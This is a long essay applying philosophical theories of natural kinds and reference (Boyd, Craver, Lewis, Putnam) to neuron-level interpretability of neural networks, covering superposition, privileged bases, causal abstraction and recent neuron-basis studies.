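Other philosophers think that Boyd asks for the wrong cause, or for a cause where none is needed. Every electron has the same mass and the same charge, but physicists know of no mechanism that keeps the two together. Matthew Slater therefore drops the mechanism in "Natural Kindness" (2015) and requires only that the cluster be stable, meaning that anything with some of the properties will probably have the rest, and that this would remain true under a range of other circumstances. A mechanism often explains the stability, but on Slater's view the stability itself makes induction safe.

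Muhammad Ali Khalidi keeps the causes but drops the requirement that they maintain a balance. "Natural Kinds as Nodes in Causal Networks" (2018) describes a kind as a point where many causal relations meet. One or more core properties occur together and regularly lead to many others. For example, having 79 protons leads to gold's density and colour, and no further process has to keep correcting the density.

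Carl Craver objects in "Mechanisms and Natural Kinds" (2009) that identifying mechanisms depends partly on human interests, and that no amount of further data will change this. If mechanisms define kinds, scientists should split a category when they find that two different mechanisms lie behind it. Psychologists split memory this way because some patients with brain damage could no longer form memories of events but could still learn new skills, so the two abilities seemed to depend on different mechanisms. Craver points out that no two brains are identical, so someone must decide how similar two mechanisms have to be to count as the same. Someone must also decide where a mechanism ends. The blood supply keeps the relevant brain cells alive, but a psychologist who studies memory will usually leave it out, while a doctor who studies strokes will not.

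### What could hold a neuron's activations together

None of these philosophers was writing about artificial networks, so applying their ideas to a neuron is an inference. A ReLU neuron is active exactly when the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero, which gives its activations something like an essence. But every ReLU neuron has a condition of this form, even one that responds to a random mix of things, so the condition can't separate good groupings from bad ones.

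Boyd's account also requires a mechanism that makes the properties cluster. The properties that might cluster are features of the input, such as the presence of a V shape, and effects of the neuron's activation on later layers and on the output. The mechanism could be the circuit, meaning the earlier units that drive the neuron and the later units that use its output. The circuit operates anew on every input, much as growth and interbreeding operate in every generation of tigers. The mechanism could also be training, which explains why the network has that circuit, as descent explains why tigers have their genes.

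A cause of either sort is not enough by itself. It must also connect the properties so that a researcher can predict some of them from others. A neuron might respond to cats and cars equally often, only because the network had too few neurons. Training caused this mixture, and the neuron's weights keep it stable. But someone who knows that the neuron is active can give only even odds that the picture contains whiskers, whereas someone who knows that it contains whiskers can be almost sure that it contains fur. The properties form two clusters, one for cats and one for cars, connected only by the neuron's activity.

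Craver's question about where a mechanism ends is especially pressing for circuits. In a typical network, many earlier neurons influence a later one at least slightly, so a circuit has no natural boundary and the researcher has to choose a cut-off. If influence falls steeply after the first few neurons, almost any reasonable cut-off will pick out the same circuit, but if it falls slowly, the researcher's choice will largely determine the result.

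There is some evidence that it drops steeply. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are as sparse a set of units as the latents of sparse autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues used this finding to build a method that traces circuits directly through neurons using gradients, which measure how much a small change in one number would change another.

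Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more realist than Craver. They argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. The two positions can be combined, since someone's interests may determine which behaviour needs explaining while the network may still determine whether the proposed explanation fits.

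### Recursive generalization

Cammarata usually explains why several things share a neuron by saying that the neuron grew from one of them to the next. He calls this recursive generalization and compares it to a branch that sprouts smaller branches. One neuron went from "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself". The first step follows spelling and the second follows meaning, so "iy" and "do it yourself" have no obvious property in common. He described the idea in a little-noticed part of a 2021 paper, before he had watched neurons grow during training.

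This connection is more a shared history than a resemblance, and biology suggests what a shared history can help predict. The closest living relatives of crocodiles are birds. Someone who knew only birds would make many bad predictions about crocodiles, but would correctly predict that they have four-chambered hearts, which lizards lack. If "do it yourself" grew out of "diy", the two phrases may likewise share something less obvious, such as the later neurons they influence or the words they make more likely. A researcher could check this. If the phrases share only the neuron, the history explains how they came to share it but supports no further prediction.

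The superposition hypothesis explains the same neurons differently. As Cammarata describes it, a network that runs out of neurons switches from grouping related things to combining unrelated ones because they don't interfere. Many other combinations would have worked almost as well, so a researcher can learn almost nothing from the particular combination.

| | Superposition | Recursive generalization |
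|---|---|---|
| What shares a neuron | Things that seldom get in each other's way | Things close to what the neuron already detects |
| What happens in a smaller network | Neurons take on more unrelated things | Neurons cover broader categories |
| How a new role appears in training | It need not have any link to the old role | It grows out of the old role |

Cammarata tested the middle row by training versions of the image classifier InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that the networks were broadly legible at every size. In the smaller networks, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. On Boyd's account, "car" is still a good cluster, unlike "car or cat", because cars of different makes all have wheels and windscreens and are found on roads.

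Cammarata's other result concerns the last layer of InceptionV1. Almost none of that layer's neurons were interpretable in the original network, and researchers took them for arbitrary mixtures. He retrained the network with standard architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and now finds 99 to 100% of the layer's neurons easy to interpret. A shortage of neurons therefore seems unlikely to have caused the mixtures, since the retrained network has no more neurons than the original. He attributes the mixtures to the old architecture. When he retrained the original design and tracked its least interpretable neurons, he saw them come to respond to too wide a range of features, though the features were related.

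Cammarata also withdraws the example that introduced superposition to many readers. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a neuron for cars seemed to spread its signal over several neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car signal there for later neurons to recover, just as the ReLU recovers A, B and C from two stored numbers in the triangle example. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure for this kind of storage.

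These results count against superposition as the explanation of InceptionV1, but they come from one family of image classifiers, and "legible" is largely one experienced researcher's judgement. The two hypotheses are also less opposed than the table suggests. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that tended to occur together sometimes merged when the network had too few dimensions to represent them separately, much like having one neuron for all cars. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways in which a neuron can respond to several things. In the simplest, the network has no more features than neurons and represents them in directions at right angles to each other, but those directions don't line up with the neurons. Each neuron then responds to a mixture of features even without superposition.

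### The Goodfire study

The technical companion to Cammarata's essay, which Goodfire published on 10 November 2026, studies language instead of images and relies on measurements instead of impressions. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. It is a mixture of experts, which means its neurons are divided into groups and only some groups operate on any given word. The researchers tested three ways in which neurons could have been useless for interpretation. Neurons might seldom play an identifiable role by themselves. They might take extreme values on inputs too varied for a short description to cover. Or the descriptions might be too imprecise to predict when a neuron will be active, and how strongly.

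For the first test they ablated (removed) the weakest 92.2% of activations on each pass through the model. This raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2.9%. If the loss were 2 on the usual logarithmic scale, that rise would mean that the model typically gave the correct next token (a word or part of a word) about 6% less probability than before. This is a small drop for removing more than nine-tenths of the activations. The average can still hide a large increase in loss on a few inputs, if the weak activations matter only there.

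Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This helps with Craver's problem, because a circuit with a few strong influences and many negligible ones has a fairly clear boundary. But it also changes the proposed kind, whose members are now the occasions when the neuron is strongly active. A description of those occasions may provide little information about the neuron's other activations.

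Tigges and colleagues then looked at causes. They traced subcircuits for a neuron's activations, recording the earlier neurons that drove each activation and the later ones that used it, and grouped similar subcircuits into "modes". Two activations can therefore share a mode even if their texts look unrelated, or belong to different modes even if their texts look alike. *NeuronScope* instead uses meaning to group the conditions that activate a neuron. To justify grouping by subcircuit, Tigges and colleagues cite the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin, who argued in 1985 that a concept is coherent because of people's theories about how its properties are connected, and that similarity alone doesn't explain this coherence. Boyd makes much the same point about kinds, but he holds that real causes, rather than people's theories, connect the properties.

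Most neurons had either one mode or one mode that mattered far more to the output than any other. When a neuron had several important modes, there were only a few. One neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. That mode could be an offshoot, since eastern Colorado has many tornadoes, but a connection thought of afterwards is weak evidence, as it was with the V shape. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. This would not be a serious problem for Boyd, since such a neuron's activations would make up two or more kinds that share a component.

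Grouping subcircuits again raises Craver's other question of how similar two mechanisms must be to count as one. For any neuron, a strict standard of similarity will produce many modes and a loose one will produce few. Tigges and colleagues therefore also examine random directions in the same space. A random direction combines many neurons in arbitrary proportions, so nobody expects it to have a function of its own. A low number of modes is informative about neurons only to the extent that random directions have more under the same standard.

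In the last part of the study, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to guess the neuron's activation on each token, in the range where the neuron is strongly active. Putting the guesses in place of the real activations recovered 73% of the damage that removing the neuron does, relative to the most that could be recovered.
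- The description served as a guide for writing new text. Some of this text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% result is the easiest to achieve, because random text is seldom close to a neuron's theme. For the Colorado neuron, passages about Utah would be a harder comparison. The 73% result is more informative, since it depends on the size of each activation and on whether the errors affect the model. The new text is good evidence that the description applies beyond the examples it was based on, but it doesn't show that the description covers everything the neuron responds to. A neuron with two unrelated modes could reach a record activation on text that matches only one of them.

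testingthewaters (2026) praises the work in a LessWrong forum reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, but notes that researchers took up interpretability to explain and anticipate what models do in unexpected situations, including ones unlike their training data. In Slater's terms, the question is how wide a range of circumstances the cluster must hold together in. Ten billion tokens of existing text cover a wide range, but a model that is under attack or pursuing a long task by itself may face circumstances outside it.

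### The Anthropic Fellows study

Two weeks later, on 23 November, Shone and Dunlap published research from the AI company Anthropic's Fellows Program. They respond to three objections that had turned researchers away from studying neurons. The first is that a neuron is active on many unrelated inputs. The second is that the way a model represents a concept seems to change from one layer to the next, so what researchers learn about neurons in one layer might not help them with the next. The third is that facts seem to be spread across many neurons, so researchers can't trace a fact such as Paris being in France to a single neuron.

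Shone and Dunlap answer by looking at what neurons contribute to the output as well as at what activates them. In the models they study, a neuron's activation is a product of two numbers, and the neuron then adds a multiple of one fixed list of numbers to a running total that passes from layer to layer:

$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\cdot u,\qquad \text{contribution}=a\,\mathbf{w}$$

Here $g$ is the gate and $u$ is the other factor. SiLU is a smooth function similar to the ReLU. When $g$ is strongly negative, $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ is close to zero, so the gate is closed and the neuron adds almost nothing. When the gate is open, the sign of $u$ determines whether the neuron adds a positive or a negative multiple of its output vector $\mathbf{w}$.

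They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find out what an output vector means. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each number in a later list would change if each number in an earlier list changed slightly. The lens averages many such tables to estimate which words a vector makes more likely. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, point out that the J-lens gives every position in a text equal weight, although some positions are so noisy that they corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts the activations into clusters and in effect discards the clusters that give poor readings.

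Shone and Dunlap's main finding is that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. On the second objection, they moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. On the third, they confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

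The 1% figure doesn't measure how many unrelated inputs a neuron responds to. A neuron could be active on hundreds of unrelated texts and still add only one concept each time. The figure also depends on the lens. If a neuron adds two concepts and the lens misses one, the neuron will seem to add only one. Still, a neuron's outputs can explain why it responds to inputs that look arbitrary. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the *Titanic* with several apparently unrelated roles. The tool that flagged these roles had looked only at earlier words, and often the neuron was detecting that "boat" came next.

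### Jade and the "John" neuron

The word "jade" covers two minerals. Jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium, while nephrite is a silicate that contains calcium, magnesium and iron. Both are tough, take a fine polish and are often green, and jewellers sell both as jade. Putnam used the example to show that one name can cover two hidden structures, and in 1992 Jaegwon Kim applied it to prediction. Suppose a geologist tests a thousand pieces of jade, finds the same density in all of them and concludes that jade has that density. If every piece was jadeite, the tests don't support any conclusion about nephrite, which is less dense. "Jade" is therefore a poor category for a geologist, although each mineral is a good one.

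A similar question arises for a neuron that Shone and Dunlap found in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It adds "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and a Gospel writer, though these inputs have little in common. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the reverse of its output vector, $-\mathbf{w}$, stands for "John".

The neuron's two cases differ from jade in a way that favours treating them as a single kind. Jadeite and nephrite produce similar polished stones through different structures, whereas the neuron produces "John" in both cases through the same structure, the vector $-\mathbf{w}$. Learning how later layers respond to that vector in one case therefore reveals something about the other. Khalidi holds that a kind should be a point where several causes meet and from which many effects follow.

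The causes of the neuron's activity are a reason to count two kinds. If one set of earlier neurons recognises hacking tools and a separate set recognises scripture, a researcher who has studied only the hacking prompts can't predict that the neuron will be active on the Gospel. Craver's rule would then require splitting the kind in two, but only if the mechanism includes those earlier neurons. If the mechanism begins at the neuron itself, there is one mechanism and no reason to split. His objection seems right here, because nothing in the network marks the neuron as the place where the mechanism starts.

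*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* helps explain why people may disagree about such a neuron. It identifies five criteria researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning: the unit is active on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a concept, has a short description, plays a single causal role, or can't be split into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The "John" neuron seems to play a single causal role, but its inputs don't seem coherent until someone thinks of the description "the next word is John".

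Researchers can test that description with other prompts that call for the same name, such as questions about the Beatle who married Yoko Ono or the American president who died in Dallas. If the neuron is active on most of them, "the next word is John" is projectible, and the password tool and the Gospel were two instances of one pattern. If it is active on only those two subjects, it is much more like jade. They could also trace the subcircuits for both prompts, as in the Goodfire study, and see whether they fall into one mode.

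Whole models can also be like jade, similar on the surface but different underneath. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Such a model could fail questions on the subject because the knowledge is gone or because something stops the model from using it. The wrong answers are similar in both cases, but the difference matters for judging whether the knowledge could come back. Most of the methods tested appear to hide the knowledge.

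### What interventions can establish

Most of the causal claims above rest on interventions, in which a researcher changes something inside the network and sees what happens. Observation alone would not be enough, because a neuron might be active whenever a text mentions Colorado and still have no effect on the output, just as a barometer falls before a storm without causing it.

Switching a neuron off shows whether the model was relying on it for a particular input, but the test can miss a real cause if other neurons do the same work. Shone and Dunlap found that models usually retain a fact until many neurons have been changed, so a model that still answers correctly after losing one neuron may have been using it. Turning a neuron up tests whether its activity is enough to produce an effect. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used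 their output vectors to steer models. The vectors worked about as well as those that researchers obtain through extra training. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons beat searches by keyword or similarity but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The evidence is therefore stronger for these neurons' effects than for which inputs they respond to.

A successful intervention can also mislead. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed in 2023 that changing a network along a chosen direction can produce the expected result through a path that the network doesn't normally use. This can happen even in a network with three neurons whose task is to output the number it receives. Neurons 1 and 3 copy the input, neuron 2 is always zero, and the output is twice neuron 2 plus neuron 3.

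| Case | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input is 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input is 1, after the intervention | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

A network carries its input to its output through neuron 3. Neuron 1 has no effect on the output, and neuron 2 is zero on every real input. A researcher suspects that the network stores its input along the direction that gives equal weight to neurons 1 and 2. The sum of those two neurons is 1 when the input is 1 and 5 when the input is 5, as the researcher expects. The researcher then gives the network a 1 and adds 2 to each of the two neurons, which raises their sum to 5. The output changes from 1 to 5, as if the direction carried the input. But the intervention worked by activating neuron 2, and it left neuron 3 unchanged.

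The mistake would be serious for Boyd's account, because the mechanism that holds a cluster together must operate in its actual members, and neuron 2 plays no part in any of them. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that Makelov and colleagues' definition of such an illusion also rules out some explanations that researchers would want to accept. The example still shows that getting the right output doesn't prove that researchers have found the right path.

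Switching the neurons off one at a time would have exposed the error, because only the loss of neuron 3 changes the output. But a researcher who sets a single neuron to a value it never reaches, or turns it on while the neurons usually active with it are off, may also be studying a state that the network never enters. One precaution is to copy in values that the neuron takes on real inputs. Another is to change the text and let the network compute the activation, as Goodfire's researchers did when they wrote text to activate a neuron. The earlier layers then produce the activation through the network's own computation, although a record activation is still outside the range in which anyone had seen the neuron operate.

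## Naturalness and the choice of coordinates

Describing a network's activations requires a choice of coordinates, which affects which groupings look simple. The neuron that responds to $x+y$ looked like a mixture of "right" and "up" until a change of axes made it look pure. If nothing favours one set of axes over another, a grouping's simplicity is a feature of the description, not of the network. Philosophers face the same problem when choosing words, and David Lewis proposed an influential solution.

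In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) counts any class of things as a property, however varied its members. Any two things then share countless properties, as Quine had noted, and properties divide reality at its joints and "everywhere else as well". Lewis therefore singles out a small minority of properties as natural. Things that share a natural property resemble each other, and natural properties affect what things can cause. He calls the other properties gerrymandered, after electoral districts with contorted boundaries.

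Naturalness comes in degrees. The perfectly natural properties are the most basic ones, and Lewis expected physics to find them. Mass and charge are plausible examples. Any other property is more natural the shorter its definition in terms of only perfectly natural ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* traces this measure to a book Lewis published in 1986. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, give the example of being negatively charged, which is much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. If charge is perfectly natural, the first property can be defined in one word, while the second also requires a definition of "spoon" in terms of particles.

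Theodore Sider raised a problem for this measure in 1995. "Green" and "grue" may both need infinitely long definitions in the language of physics, in which case the measure would make them equally natural. By 2011 he was more hopeful that finite definitions exist, but he thought naturalness also depends on other factors, such as whether a property appears in simple and strong generalisations.

Sider also extended naturalness from properties to logic. He argued that at least one of "and" and "or" matches the structure of the world, and so does at least one of "some" and "every". This matters for measuring the length of a definition, which consists of basic words and ways of joining them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties* warns that the choice of ways to join words may make a significant difference to the ranking. Logic alone doesn't supply a unique shortest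 list of them. *Crash Course on Naturalness* (Sider 2024) points out that "not" and "and" are enough to build every other way of combining true and false sentences, but so are "not" and "or".

Lewis himself saw that description length is no use until something fixes the vocabulary. He thought that the laws of nature belong to whichever true theory best balances simplicity and informativeness. But any true theory, however complex, can be stated in three words, "Everything is F", if "F" is defined to apply to things in exactly those possible worlds where the theory holds. Lewis therefore allowed only words for perfectly natural properties in the axioms. This blocks the trick, but it means that length can't be used to find out which properties are perfectly natural, because we need to know them before we can measure it. A researcher could similarly coin a word for "whatever activates neuron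 400" and get a very short description of the neuron, but it wouldn't help predict anything.

### A network's own vocabulary

The complete list of a neural network's basic operations is known because engineers wrote it. Most of what a network computes comes from weighted sums and a few nonlinear functions such as the ReLU. No source here applies Lewis's measure to networks, but counting operations is an obvious way to do it.

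Let $a$ and $b$ be two features that are each either 0 or 1. A single ReLU neuron is enough to detect "both", and a single neuron with an offset is enough for "at least one". "Exactly one" takes two neurons:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{both}&=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)\\ \text{at least one}&=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)\\ \text{exactly one}&=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)\end{aligned}$$

So for this kind of network, neither "and" nor "or" is more basic than the other. A logician who starts with "and", "or" and "not" needs four connectives, counting repeats, to write "exactly one of $a$ and $b$" as "($a$ or $b$) and not ($a$ and $b$)".

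Counting operations alone doesn't determine which directions in a layer are basic, because the count depends on the choice of axes. In a layer of 512 neurons, a researcher can specify neuron 7 by its index alone, but needs 512 weights to specify a random direction. If the researcher rotates the axes so that the first one lies along the random direction, that direction needs only an index, and neuron 7 may need 512 weights. The network gives us a reason to prefer one of these descriptions only if its next operation acts differently on the two sets of axes.

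### Rotations and the ReLU

Suppose that one layer multiplies its input by a table of weights $W_1$, the next multiplies the result by $W_2$, and nothing happens in between. Let $R$ be any rotation and $R^{\mathsf T}$ the rotation that reverses it. Then

$$W_2W_1\mathbf{x}=(W_2R^{\mathsf T})(RW_1)\,\mathbf{x}$$

The network on the right has different activations in the middle but the same output on every input, so the function it computes can't make the original axes special. The same is true of any reversible linear change of coordinates, including one that stretches some directions more than others.

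A ReLU between the two layers breaks this symmetry. Take the activations $\mathbf{h}=(1,-1)$ and a rotation by 45 degrees:

$$R=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad R\mathbf{h}=(\sqrt2,\;0)$$

1. Applied directly, the ReLU replaces the −1 with zero and gives (1, 0).
2. Applied after the rotation, it finds no negative number in (√2, 0) and changes nothing. Rotating back gives (1, −1).

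Rotating a layer's activations before a ReLU generally gives a different result from rotating them afterwards, so the next layer's weights can't in general undo a rotation that happens before the ReLU. They can undo a reordering of the neurons or a rescaling by positive factors, because the ReLU applies the same function to every neuron and multiplying a number by a positive factor doesn't change its sign. The ReLU therefore singles out the neurons' axes, but not their order or units. Researchers call axes that a network's operations single out in this way a privileged basis.

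Newer neurons whose activation is the product of a gate and a second factor also have a privileged basis, because the network multiplies the two separately for each neuron. But reversing the signs of both the second factor and the output vector leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so which direction of such a neuron counts as positive is a convention. For example, the minus sign on the vector that stands for "John" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has no significance of its own.

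Language models also have a residual stream, a running total that passes from layer to layer. Layers read it through tables of weights and write to it by addition. *content based privilege transformer residual streams*, a LessWrong post, notes that the model should compute the same function if the stream and all those weights are rotated together. Many models divide the stream by a measure of its overall length before a layer reads it. Rotations preserve lengths and stretches generally don't, so with this step rotations still leave the function unchanged, but most stretches would change it. The stream then resembles ordinary space as Sider describes it, whose structure includes distances but not directions, since "up" only means away from the nearest very massive body.

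Coordinate 300 of the stream should then be no more likely to carry information than a random direction. But Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that individual coordinates do have a special status in trained models. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common method of adjusting weights during training, and rule out two other explanations, the normalisation step and the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

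Adam divides the gradient for each weight by that gradient's typical recent size, so its steps depend on the choice of axes. Suppose the gradients for two weights are steadily 3 and 1. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in a 3 to 1 ratio. Adam divides 3 by 3 and 1 by 1, so it moves them equally. If the axes were rotated so that the whole gradient lay along the first, Adam would move the weights only along that axis, which is a 3 to 1 ratio in the old coordinates. When *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* replaced Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent in a model with 12 million parameters, the privileged axes did not appear. The model was small, so this result may not carry over to large ones.

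Someone could rotate the residual stream of a finished model without changing what the model computes, so the axes that Adam leaves there are a trace of training. Rotating the neurons would change the computation, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. A realist who looks for kinds in the network's computation therefore has a reason to start with neurons, and no similar reason to start with the stream's coordinates.

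A privileged basis is only a reason to start with the neurons, because a basis can be privileged and still be meaningless. A ReLU network with random weights has privileged axes, though it has learned nothing for its neurons to represent. The last layer of the original InceptionV1 also had ReLUs, and almost none of its neurons were interpretable. *Residual Streams*, a personal blog, distinguishes a privileged basis, in which something encourages features to line up with the axes, from an aligned basis, in which they do line up. ReLUs guarantee only that the basis is privileged.

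### Putnam's argument about reference

In the late 1970s Hilary Putnam raised a more radical problem about interpretation, which he used against realism. In Sider's simplified version, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that words get their meanings only from a body of sentences that must come out true. Any interpretation that makes those sentences true is then a correct one.
2. Take any other theory that is consistent with those sentences. There is a mathematical model, meaning a set of objects with a class of them for each word, in which both the sentences and the theory are true.
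3. If the model has as many objects as the physical world has things, pair them off one to one.
4. Let each word apply to the physical things that are paired with the objects in its class. Every sentence that was true in the model is now true of the physical world.
5. The theory is therefore true on a correct interpretation, whatever the world is like.

Suppose there are three pebbles, none of them radioactive, and a theory on which exactly one pebble is radioactive, all radioactive pebbles are heavy, and exactly two pebbles are heavy. The theory is true if we interpret "radioactive" as applying to the first pebble and "heavy" as applying to the first two. Putnam would treat the objection that radioactive things make a Geiger counter click as one more sentence for the interpretation to satisfy, and "click" is as open to reinterpretation as "radioactive".

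Lewis agreed that the argument is valid but rejected its first premise. He proposed that what words mean must also depend on the things they refer to, in addition to which of our sentences are true. Natural properties are more eligible to be meant than gerrymandered ones, so if two interpretations make the same sentences true, the one that assigns the more natural properties is correct. This rule has to hold without anyone stating it, because the words used to state it would also need interpretation.

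According to the reply described in *Lewisian naturalness*, the strange interpretations are rejected because they require longer definitions. Anyone who defines a word through a rearrangement of things has to spell out the rearrangement. The philosopher Robert Williams has since objected that everyday words such as "chair" would have enormously long definitions in the language of particles, so some unintended interpretation in terms of numbers might give them shorter ones.

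### Matching a network to any algorithm

Researchers who say that a network carries out a certain algorithm are also interpreting the network so that a theory comes out true. Causal abstraction, a standard framework for checking such claims, tests whether changes inside the network have the effects that the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that, without further restrictions, such claims almost always pass this test.

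One of their tasks is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The test works as follows:

1. A reversible function, the alignment map, turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers of the same length.
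2. The researcher sets aside some of these numbers to stand for the algorithm's variable.
3. The network reads another sentence, in which the first person named is the giver. The researcher copies the numbers for the variable from that sentence into the run on the mango sentence, reverses the map and lets the network finish.
4. The algorithm predicts that the answer will change to Kristi. The score is the share of such swaps in which the network's answer matches the prediction.

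The researcher trains the alignment map to make this score as high as possible. Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect map exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
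- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task correctly.

In a simple example, a network receives two digits, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Its hidden layer has a distinct state for each of the four inputs. One algorithm for the task copies the first digit, then compares it with the second. Another checks whether the digits are the same, then negates the result.

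| Input | Hidden state | Labels for "copy the first digit" | Labels for "are they the same?" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | $s_1$ | first 0, second 0 | same, second 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | $s_2$ | first 0, second 1 | different, second 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | $s_3$ | first 1, second 0 | different, second 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | $s_4$ | first 1, second 1 | same, second 1 | 0 |

Suppose we start with the input (0, 1) and copy in the value of the first digit from (1, 1). The labels become "first 1, second 1", which belong to state $s_4$, and the output is 0, as the copying algorithm predicts. If we instead copy in "same" from (1, 1), the labels become "same, second 1", which also belong to $s_4$, and the output is again 0, as the other algorithm predicts. Every other swap works too. Both algorithms get a perfect score because we can attach the labels to the states in any way that makes the predictions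 true, as with the pairing in Putnam's argument.

The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find one. They compared three kinds of map. The simplest leaves the neurons as they are, the next applies a linear change of axes that preserves lengths, and the most flexible is a reversible neural network.

One experiment used small networks that take four lists of numbers and decide whether the first pair and the last pair either both match or both differ. With linear maps, the scores for two of the algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the network no longer kept the variables in usable form there. The fall disappeared with non-linear maps. Even a network with random weights scored over 80% with the most complex map. One algorithm, which copies the first list, stayed at about 50% with every map, and Sutter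 and colleagues suspect the maps were not powerful enough.

The experiment with names used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task. But non-linear maps matched the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was perfect when the weights were still random. This result goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, though the model began to solve the task only at about step 3,000. Linear maps scored almost perfectly only once training had finished.

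### Are linear maps a discovery or a stipulation?

Restricting the maps to linear ones blocks the trivial result, much as Lewis's eligible properties block Putnam's. In the two-digit example, suppose the four hidden states lie at the corners of a square, with the first digit along one side and the second along the other. A change of axes can then isolate the first digit, and a swap always leaves the network at one of the corners. No change of axes isolates "same" in this way, because a swap can leave the network at a point that no input produces. So a linear test favours the copying algorithm. Once the researcher has adopted the linear rule, the result depends on how the network's states are arranged, and a different arrangement could favour the other algorithm.

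The rule itself is harder to justify, because nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly. The dilemma in their paper's title is that a researcher who uses only linear maps may miss this information, but one who allows every map will find whatever they look for.

The network's own operations still provide a reason for the rule. A layer begins by taking weighted sums, so it can immediately use information that lies along a direction, whereas the network may need several more layers to extract information in a more tangled form. Preferring linear maps is therefore less arbitrary than preferring tidy descriptions. But a network with many layers left can do a good deal of untangling, so the difference is one of degree and doesn't justify a sharp line between linear maps and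 all others.

The Pythia results also favour linear maps, because the maps' scores rose as the model learned the task. There would be no reason to expect this if the restriction to linear maps had no connection to how the network works. Sutter and colleagues find this argument appealing but say they can't formalise it. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task by itself. The restriction therefore seems to be a stipulation with some evidence behind it, and what researchers find by adopting it can be a genuine discovery.

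Another safeguard is to require that a map predict successfully outside its training examples. A researcher can apply this test without assuming linearity or first deciding how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names. It succeeded on new sentences with those names but didn't project to other names, where its score was low, so a researcher using this test could reject it.

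### Circuits without a unique explanation

Restricting the maps doesn't guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. The network for the function in the table above had two hidden layers of three neurons each. In statistics, a quantity is "identifiable" if ideal data would determine it uniquely. The paper applies this term to two ways of explaining a network.

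One approach is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour by itself, and then work out what each component does. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that made no errors. They also found several ways to interpret a given circuit's neurons as logical steps, all consistent with the activations. The other approach is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network using swaps like those described above. Several algorithms scored perfectly, and a single algorithm could do so in several places.

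These searches looked for each variable in a set of neurons, without any rotation or flexible map, so the neurons' privileged axes were not enough to single out one explanation. Simple redundancy can cause this. If two neurons do the same work and either would be enough, a circuit with the first and a circuit with the second both reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly, which leaves no reason to prefer one on that basis.

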